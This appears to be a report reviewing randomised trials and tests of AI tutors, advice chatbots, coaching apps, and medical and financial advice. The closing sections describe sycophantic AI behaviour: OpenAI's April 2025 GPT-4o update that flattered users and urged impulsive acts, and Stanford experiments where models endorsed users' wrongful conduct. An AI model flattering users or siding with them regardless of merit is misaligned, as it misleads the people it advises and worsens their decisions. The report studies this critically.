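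Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger trial, run in 12 schools in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. The trial randomly assigned half of its 48 mathematics classes to spend two of their four weekly lessons using Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks questions meant to lead students to the answer. These classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had their usual lessons.

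On a test without AI, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, with a wide confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, but the main analysis included only the 1,423 who had results from both the start and the end. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, dropping out was unrelated to the kind of lessons students had, which makes it less likely that the losses explain the gain.

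The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone found a larger effect than the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, possibly because of the teachers' role. Students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help, whereas teachers in Sierra Leone had students use Gemini in class. As a result, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours Google had requested. But the new lessons also introduced devices, work in pairs and a set structure, and the trial can't separate the effects of these changes from Gemini's.

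Stronger students gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each SD that a student started above average. On that estimate, a student who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD, so this tutor may have done little for the students who most needed help.

### Mistakes in the tutoring

An AI tutor that writes its own exercises can mark a correct answer wrong. In *StudentBench*, students could dispute the marking, and they did so for 2.4% of answers in mathematics and 0.5% in the verbal section. With GPT-5.4 mini, they disputed about 11% of mathematics answers.

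These figures count students' disputes, and nobody checked how many were real errors. Students will have disputed some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. The figures still seem to reflect quality to some extent. Northcutt and colleagues had experienced GRE tutors compare the models' lesson plans, and the models whose mathematics examples the tutors judged more accurate drew fewer disputes. Measuring the rate of real errors would require experts to solve a random sample of the exercises themselves.

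Tutors also have to work out why a student went wrong, and current models are less impressive at this. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) used 100 student answers from transcripts of human tutoring in mathematics. Two experts classified the problem behind each answer, for example as a misunderstood concept, a slip in carrying out the right method, or impossible to tell from the transcript. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then did the same.

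The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against the answers the experts settled on. The experts had scored only 0.59 against each other before they discussed their 29 disagreements. The sample deliberately included many cases that are hard to tell apart, which made agreement harder.

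The models also tended to make the same mistake, which is more worrying. When the experts decided there was too little evidence for a diagnosis, the models declined to give one only 40% of the time, and 35% of the time they said the student had misunderstood a concept. One student was cut off halfway through a division that had been correct so far, and all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding. A tutor that acts on that diagnosis would reteach something the student already knows. Asking a second model to check the diagnosis may not help much, because the models agreed with each other more (0.76 to 0.78) than with the experts. Cohn and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.6 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, and it did no better.

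How often an AI tutor gives away the solution depends heavily on its instructions and training. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that GPT-5 often revealed the full solution and the final answer when acting as a tutor. In Sierra Leone, only 2.1% of the messages from Gemini's Guided Learning gave a direct solution. Conversations there averaged about 15 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, roughly one conversation in seven would include a direct solution, or fewer if some conversations contained several. Giving a direct solution isn't always a mistake, since a student who is still stuck after several tries may learn more from seeing the solution than from another question.

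## The UK trial of personal advice from a chatbot

Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial of personal advice from GPT-4o in July 2025. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial measured whether people said they had acted on the advice and how they felt afterwards. These are easier to observe than whether the advice was good, because researchers can't find that out by giving people a test, and the effects of advice about a job or a marriage may take years to appear.

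The 2,302 participants, who were broadly representative of UK adults, first filled in questionnaires about their mood, sleep, health, work and social life. They chose one of three topics (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or found their job boring. They then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The advice groups discussed a problem, and the control group discussed a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

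The researchers varied three parts of GPT-4o's hidden instructions and tested every combination, which produced eight advice groups. The instructions either asked for specific steps or allowed general advice of the kind a friend might give. They either told GPT-4o briefly to keep the user safe or listed detailed rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to an expert when necessary. They also either included or left out the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The researchers could then measure the effect of each change by comparing the four groups that had it with the four that did not.

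### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The control group had advice to follow because GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies in roughly two of every five exchanges.

Nobody checked whether participants had booked the appointment or rewritten the CV. Some will have misremembered, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. These errors probably inflated the figures in both groups, so the gap of 16 percentage points is more trustworthy than the 75.6%. But GPT-4o gave more advice in conversations about personal problems, so people in the advice groups had more chances to follow at least one suggestion.

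Of the three changes to the instructions, only adding personal information made a clear difference to whether people followed the advice. The share who did was 77.7% with personal information, compared with 73.6% without it. The estimated effect is small and imprecise, with a 95% credible interval from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in everyday products, which may store months of conversations, but they did not test this.

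They also found little sign that people were more careful when more was at stake. A language model rated the stakes of the most important piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. The estimated link between stakes and compliance was slightly negative, but the data are compatible with no link. People who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, though 62% did.

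The researchers think this means developers should build in strong safeguards rather than rely on users to be cautious. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The stakes rating covered one piece of advice, but a conversation could contain several. If GPT-4o suggested both leaving a partner and getting more sleep, a participant could go to bed earlier and truthfully report following its advice. High-stakes advice can also be good, and it isn't reckless to see a doctor about chest pain because a chatbot recommended it.

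### Well-being after the conversation

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into a single well-being score, in units of roughly one standard deviation, and compared how much each group's score had changed since the start. Straight after the conversation, the change in the advice groups was 0.09 lower than in the control group (credible interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up it was 0.02 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero (−0.07 to 0.04).

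The first result, which the paper describes as a temporary reduction in well-being, is a difference between two groups. The researchers also report that talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while, which may explain most of the difference.

The second result is good evidence that one session of advice had at most a tiny lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The test was demanding, though, because the score covered sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life, and was measured three weeks later. A single conversation with a friend or a doctor would probably not raise it either. The score might also not reflect a benefit limited to the problem the participant brought. Someone who settled a dispute with their manager might answer most of the 90 items as before.

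Luettgau and colleagues looked for individuals who got much worse, using two very short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. About 6 to 8% of people crossed the threshold for possible illness or worsened by a meaningful amount, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies. Without a control group, readers could easily have blamed the advice for all of these cases.

But the control group had only about 250 people, so this comparison can't rule out moderate harm. By a rough calculation, the advice could have raised the rate of worsening by two or three percentage points without the trial detecting it. The trial was much too small to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

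### Why the improvement among advice-followers proves little

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not. In the advice groups, the difference in well-being between them at the follow-up was 0.11. Followers also rated the advice about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better.

Participants who followed the advice may have improved for other reasons. The researchers randomly assigned the conversations, but participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. Those who did may have been more motivated to change their lives, and might have improved anyway. Feeling better could also have led people to follow the advice. Someone whose low mood lifts for an unrelated reason, for example, may find it easier to take the daily walk that GPT-4o suggested.

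In the control group, people who followed the advice about their hobbies also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17, so the benefit was not specific to advice about personal problems. Much of the difference was already there at the end of the conversation, before anyone had time to follow the advice, when it was 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the control group. Followers and non-followers evidently differed from the start, or at least reacted differently to the conversation.

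The advice may still have helped. The share of people who followed advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the control group. If following it raised well-being by 0.11, the average in the advice groups would rise by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is too small for this trial to detect. A better test would randomly give some people a chatbot's advice and others none, then check whether the particular problem had improved.

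### Harmful replies

The trial's most reassuring result is that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful, even before filtering. The detailed safety rules did not measurably reduce this rate, but harmful replies were so rare that the trial could have detected only a large reduction.

What counts as harmful is also partly a matter of opinion. The professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the field. By comparison, the two experts who diagnosed students' mistakes for Cohn and colleagues reached 0.59. Luettgau and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters and the examples raters disagreed on most. This made the training data more consistent but left out the cases where even professionals struggle to say whether advice is safe. The team also did not test whether GPT-4o's technical advice, for example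 on medicines, was correct.

The low rate applies to ordinary people with mostly ordinary problems. The researchers did not recruit patients, they told participants to treat the advice with caution, and each person had only one conversation on one subject. Someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night for months is in a very different situation. ChatGPT users also don't have this trial's filter. The trial tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. These may give better advice, but they may also be more persuasive, so it's hard to say whether people would follow their advice more or less often.

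### Trials of AI coaching

A coach usually helps people choose a goal and then checks on their progress. Only a few randomised trials have tested chatbots in this role, and most are short or small.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) is one of the better studies. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné asked 517 employed adults, mainly in the United Kingdom and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. The control group only typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their work and priorities. The third group discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

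Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.02 in the control group, 3.34 in the questionnaire group and 3.45 in the Leon group. The Leon group's average was 0.33 SD above the control group's, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 0.08 SD above the questionnaire group's, which could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire produced about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain over the control group, although the questionnaire's gain was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

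The comparison with the questionnaire may be somewhat biased against Leon. The analysis included only 323 of the 517 people. Fifty-three had left the questionnaire group during the first session, when the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, so those who stayed may have been unusually determined.

The paper's title attributes Leon's effect to social accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone. People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable than the others, and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. But determined people may both feel more accountable and get more done, whatever the chatbot does. The comparison between people who followed GPT-4o's advice and those who did not has the same weakness.

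Exercise is easier to measure because a watch can count steps. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks in *Bloom*. Everyone's app had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they exercised. Half also had a chatbot coach called Beebo, which the team based on an earlier coach that used GPT-4. Beebo helped people make and change their plans, and its language model also wrote their reminders.

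Both groups became much more active, walking an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. People tend to move more when they have just joined an exercise study, so the app may not have caused all of the increase. The study found no measurable benefit from adding Beebo. Daily steps rose by 692 less in the group with Beebo than in the other group, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

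People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app and reported a larger increase in their belief that exercise was good for them. Jörke and colleagues think such changes in attitude could lead to more exercise later. That's possible, but four weeks is too short to find out, and they did not test whether the differences in attitude were larger than chance would produce. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), another study of exercise chatbots, lasted six weeks but had only 13 participants. All of them used GPT-4o coaches, which differed in how much empathy they expressed.

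In both the career trial and the exercise trial, people in the control condition that shared most of the programme's structure did about as well as people who used the chatbot. This suggests that much of the benefit of AI coaching comes from setting goals and making plans, which people can do without a chatbot.

### AI coaches compared with human coaches

The strongest trial comparing AI with human coaches did not use a chatbot. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues randomly referred 368 adults at risk of type 2 diabetes to an app or to a programme with human coaches (*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, 2025). The app sent personalised notifications about diet, exercise and weight (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People*, 2025). The human coaches taught groups by video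 call.

After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a target based on weight, exercise and blood sugar. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the app if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. That margin is generous when only about 32% succeed with human coaches, but the results make a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely.

The app's main advantage was that more people started the programme, about 93% of those referred to it compared with 83% of those referred to human coaches, whose sessions participants had to fit into their schedules. But at the end, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*. The app didn't converse with users, so a chatbot might satisfy more of them, but it might also take more of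 their time. The Johns Hopkins trial was the only randomised one among the 11 studies in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a 2026 review of this field.

There is less evidence on workplace coaching. Deeper Signals, a company that sells personality assessments to employers, reports that an earlier AI coach matched human coaches at helping people reach their goals, but this result came from comparing two separate trials. In 2026, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack directly compared a chatbot, human coaches and a control group in a trial of only 114 senior leaders, about 38 in each group, and did not reproduce the result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have registered another direct comparison, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, which they plan to finish in July 2027.

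Most of these trials relied on people's own reports of their progress. Researchers can test business advice more rigorously by looking at the accounts. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which AI advice helped entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well, while revenue and profit fell among the weaker performers. The stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, and the weaker ones were more likely to follow generic recommendations. The entrepreneurs chose which suggestions to follow, so this difference may not fully explain the losses. But Luettgau and colleagues would have counted both groups as having followed the advice, and their trial had no measure of income to tell them apart.

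## Accuracy of health and money advice: the Oxford trial and related tests

Company accounts can show whether business advice worked. To test medical advice, researchers can have doctors write fictional cases to which they already know the right answer, then compare people's decisions with that answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, run by a team led by the University of Oxford. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is exhausted and constantly out of breath (University of Oxford). Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance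 or seeing their family doctor. Some could consult one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

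Accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for choosing the next step. Accuracy on the next step had less room to fall, because the models got it wrong 44% of the time even when given every detail. Better communication could have prevented most of the mistakes about the condition, but many of the mistakes about what to do would have remained. Mistakes about what to do are more serious, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the illness.

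### Where the accuracy was lost

Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. Participants had read the whole scenario, but they didn't know which details mattered and left out some that a doctor would have asked about.

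The models' replies depended heavily on what people wrote. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes two participants given the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. In some of the 30 conversations, the models also gave misleading or false information.

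Finally, the models often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and participants had trouble telling them apart. A user can therefore pick the wrong condition even when the chatbot lists the right one.

A more knowledgeable model might help very little if users still make mistakes in describing their symptoms or reading the reply. Suppose users give enough information 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out of the reply 50% of the time. The 70% and 50% are invented for illustration. Users would end up with the right condition in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 33%, of cases. Raising the 95% to 100% would only increase the result to 35%.

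The participants were also pretending to be ill. Real patients can check whether it hurts when they press on their stomach, and have more reason to keep asking, but they may also be frightened, and nobody has written down their symptoms for them. It's hard to say whether they would do better or worse. Because the control group had the internet, the trial shows that these three models gave people no advantage over the sources they already used, not that chatbots are useless.

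Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exams nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. This is a problem for research on suicidal crises, which depends heavily on simulated users.

### Tests of newer models

All three models in the trial date from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. A newer model could recover some of the lost accuracy by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation, but only a trial with real users can show whether it does.

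Tests with prepared questions suggest that chatbots are still weak at judging how urgently someone needs care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked again. But all three models sometimes treated a problem as less urgent than it was and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

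Riddle also describes a test of ChatGPT by researchers including Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, in which the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Nadkarni said it recognised textbook emergencies but did worse at judging how long a patient could safely wait. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT.

### Doctors' grades for 888 answers

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) studied only the chatbots' answers. The team assembled 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" About a third concerned babies and children, a third women's health and a third general medicine. The team entered each question into four public chatbots in late 2024, and 15 doctors graded the answers without knowing which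 chatbot had written them. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in February 2026.

Doctors marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a written reply from a specialist. They also marked it as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm a patient.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% |
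| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (3.0 for 15 answers) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The 7.7% for Gemini is calculated from the paper's significance tests. Claude gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini. The differences from GPT-4o and Llama are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from Gemini could be.

The most common fault was answering without asking the patient anything. For example, GPT-4o was asked how to loosen mucus in a child's throat and suggested water, soup or herbal tea without checking the child's age, which the question didn't give. That advice is harmless for a six-year-old, but water can kill a young baby. All four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is.

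The chatbots usually failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine, while the other 133 got a mix of the two. Someone who asks two chatbots may therefore notice a disagreement, which is a good reason to call a doctor, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is safe.

GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in the study by Draelos and colleagues is 150 times the 0.09% rate of potentially harmful replies that Luettgau and colleagues found with an earlier version of the model. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the two teams counted, and neither figure is a general error rate for GPT-4o. The UK trial included chats about hobbies and careers, and the team did not check whether medical advice was correct. Draelos and colleagues used only requests for medical advice, many of them about babies and pregnancy,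 and their doctors also penalised missing warnings.

Only one doctor graded each answer, and a stricter or more lenient doctor might have produced different rates. The comparison between chatbots is more trustworthy, because the same doctor graded all four answers to a question. The study also had no human answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect doctors to give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time, partly because they know the patient and can see the medical record. That is plausible, but a doctor answering the same one-line questions about a stranger might not do nearly as well.

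A smaller 2026 study found a similar rate of unsafe advice on a single subject, nerve pain caused by diabetes. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, 28 of 300 answers (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them seriously so.

### Why a graded answer is not a decision

The doctors judged whether an answer would be safe to follow, whereas the Oxford trial measured what people decided after a conversation. A reader can misunderstand an excellent answer and make a bad decision. An unsafe answer also doesn't always lead to a bad decision, for example if a parent already knows not to give a newborn water, although most people in the UK trial of personal advice said they had followed GPT-4o's suggestions.

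Grading answers to fixed questions also can't measure how much accuracy is lost when people describe their problems in their own words. Draelos and colleagues used correctly spelled questions from a search engine because they had no access to real conversations. A team at Duke University has since collected 11,000 real conversations, according to Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026). The team found that patients' questions look nothing like exam questions and are often emotional or leading. An answer can be technically correct but unsafe because it misses something important about the patient.

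Graded tests are still worth running because they can reveal specific dangers, such as advice to give babies water. But a company overstates the evidence if it cites these tests to show that its chatbot helps patients make better decisions.

### Simulated lifetimes of financial advice

Seeing whether a chatbot's savings advice leads to a comfortable retirement could take 40 years, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated those years in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. After screening, they kept the messages from 952 people.

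One simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 a year and has $24,380 in savings. The program randomly picks the messages of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replies to the messages in at most 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into amounts, here $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save. The program then draws random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, based on US data, and repeats the process with the same person at 27. The researchers simulated 1,000 such lives from age 22 to at most 89.

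The general principles of the advice were sound. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, while more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. GPT-5.2 recommended funds that hold many companies' shares, and safer investments after about 45. It also brought up things people hadn't asked about, with 84% of its replies mentioning keeping money readily available when only 6% of respondents had.

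This comparison favors the chatbot because it compares simulated people who follow advice perfectly every year with real people. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned any stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The advice was worse after a financial shock. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. In the economists' standard model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings. Some caution is reasonable when someone doesn't know how long unemployment will last, but halving spending defeats much of the purpose of an emergency fund.

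Adding all the person's financial details to the messages hardly changed the advice after job loss, so missing information doesn't explain this weakness. The advice improved when the researchers replaced the messages with a structured request, which also described the economic environment and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in planning over a lifetime. So the way people frame a question can matter, as well as the facts they include. Even with the structured request, the model did not rebalance investments, which means selling some of what has grown to restore the intended mix.

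### Different users, different advice

Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who had, a difference of about $100,000. Women's messages led to 4.1% less than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks to women. Lower average wealth doesn't prove the advice was worse, since stocks are riskier.

To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". When a woman had written the message and it was labelled as a woman's, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.5 percentage points lower in that year. About two-thirds of the difference came from what women wrote and one-third from the label alone. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies the same split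 to the gap in lifetime wealth, but the experiment measured only single years of advice.

Random variation affected any one user more. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the standard deviation was typically 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share in stocks and $3,220 for recommended yearly spending. Unlike a consistent tilt, these variations partly cancel out over many years.

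Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice overall, with the same weakness after job loss. But the simulation leaves out much of what people need help with. "Debt" was one of the most common words in the messages, yet simulated people can't borrow, and they don't buy homes or insurance. They also never ask a follow-up question. The study doesn't show whether real people would act on the advice.

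### Helping people ask the question

A chatbot that answers complete questions correctly may still give wrong answers when people leave out important details. A doctor or financial adviser who suggests using a chatbot should therefore help the person write the question. For a health problem, that means including the person's age, medicines, any pregnancy, and when and how suddenly the symptoms began. It may also help to have the chatbot ask for missing details before it answers, and to check afterwards what the person understood. The Oxford trial did not test whether this kind of help works.

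The doctors Riddle interviewed still see a use for chatbots. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, considers chatbot advice much better than nothing. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommends using chatbots shortly before or after a doctor's appointment, when a professional can fill in what the patient left out. He advises against relying on them to decide whether something is an emergency.

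## Agreement with the user: the Stanford experiments on sycophancy

In the medical and financial tests, people often got poor advice because they left something out. People can also get poor advice because the chatbot agrees with them too readily. Someone who asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner has usually told only their own side, and nobody else from the dinner is there to correct it.

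### How approval ratings reward agreement

In the later stages of training, a model writes replies to many prompts and the developer's system rates them. The developer then adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings can reflect whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

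Users' ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a reply solved the user's problem or just took their side. Suppose users compare two equally well-informed replies about a quarrel, and 55% of the time (an invented figure) they prefer the one that says they were right. A single rating shows almost nothing about this preference, but training uses a great many ratings, which together push the model towards agreement.

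### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

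The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It went with the users' reaction, and later said this was the wrong call. If people tend to like agreement, testing whether users like a model will favour a sycophantic one, just as training on their ratings does.

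This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, and it included no measurements. The company changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the users' ratings contributed.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the best-known study of sycophancy in personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

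The researchers used three sets of queries. The first set consisted of general requests for advice, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of newspaper-style advice columnists and with the most popular replies on Reddit. The second set came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. The third set consisted of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

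| Queries | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts whose authors Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the difference is in percentage points. For the general requests, the paper's figure labels each bar with its difference from the human baseline of 39%. The models were 48 points higher, so their rate was about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 48% would have made it about 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), although the last has no human baseline.

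These rates leave out most of the replies to the first and third sets, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that clearly approved or disapproved. For the general requests, the median number counted was 885 out of 3,027. When the researchers calculated clear approvals as a share of all replies, nine of the 11 models still approved more often than people did, but Mistral 7B and Qwen did not.

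The 51% is also hard to interpret. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the user 50% of the time. To tell bias towards the user from poor judgment, we would need to know how often the models sided with users whom Reddit had cleared. The replies do suggest bias, though. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park because there were no bins. The answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". When the models could answer freely, their approval rate was 56%.

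A chatbot can approve of a user's behavior indirectly. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. It never told the user they were right, and a reader could easily mistake its academic tone for neutrality.

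### Whether Reddit is a fair standard

Reddit commenters are strangers who lose nothing by being harsh. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to excerpts in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that popular online comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too, and warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic.

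In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agree that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often see chatbots as neutral, and they found similar results with paid online raters. They leave open how chatbots would compare with people close to the user.

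A close friend might well approve as often as GPT-4o does, but most people know that their friends are biased and may not expect this of a chatbot. In written impressions from the later live-chat experiment, 7% of participants who had talked to a flattering chatbot mentioned that it was objective or unbiased, about the same share as among those who had talked to a critical one (8%).

### The live chats about real conflicts

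Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects users, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own life, for example over excluding someone or meddling in someone's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, chosen at random.

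After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75), on a scale that combined apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour.

The paper also reports these differences as about 25% more conviction and 10% less willingness. These percentages depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have produced about 33% and 13%, so the differences in points are more informative. The published figures imply that people who talked to the flattering version still averaged slightly above the middle of the scale for willingness to make amends.

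Participants rated the flattering version's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted that version more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. This supports OpenAI's explanation that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half the replies had a warm, human tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. In the other, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Neither the tone nor the stated source made a detectable difference to how strongly flattery affected people's conviction or their willingness to make amends, although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Labelling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

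The flattering chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely raised the other person's point of view. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of its messages mentioned why that person might see things differently.

### A flattering chatbot compared with a critical one

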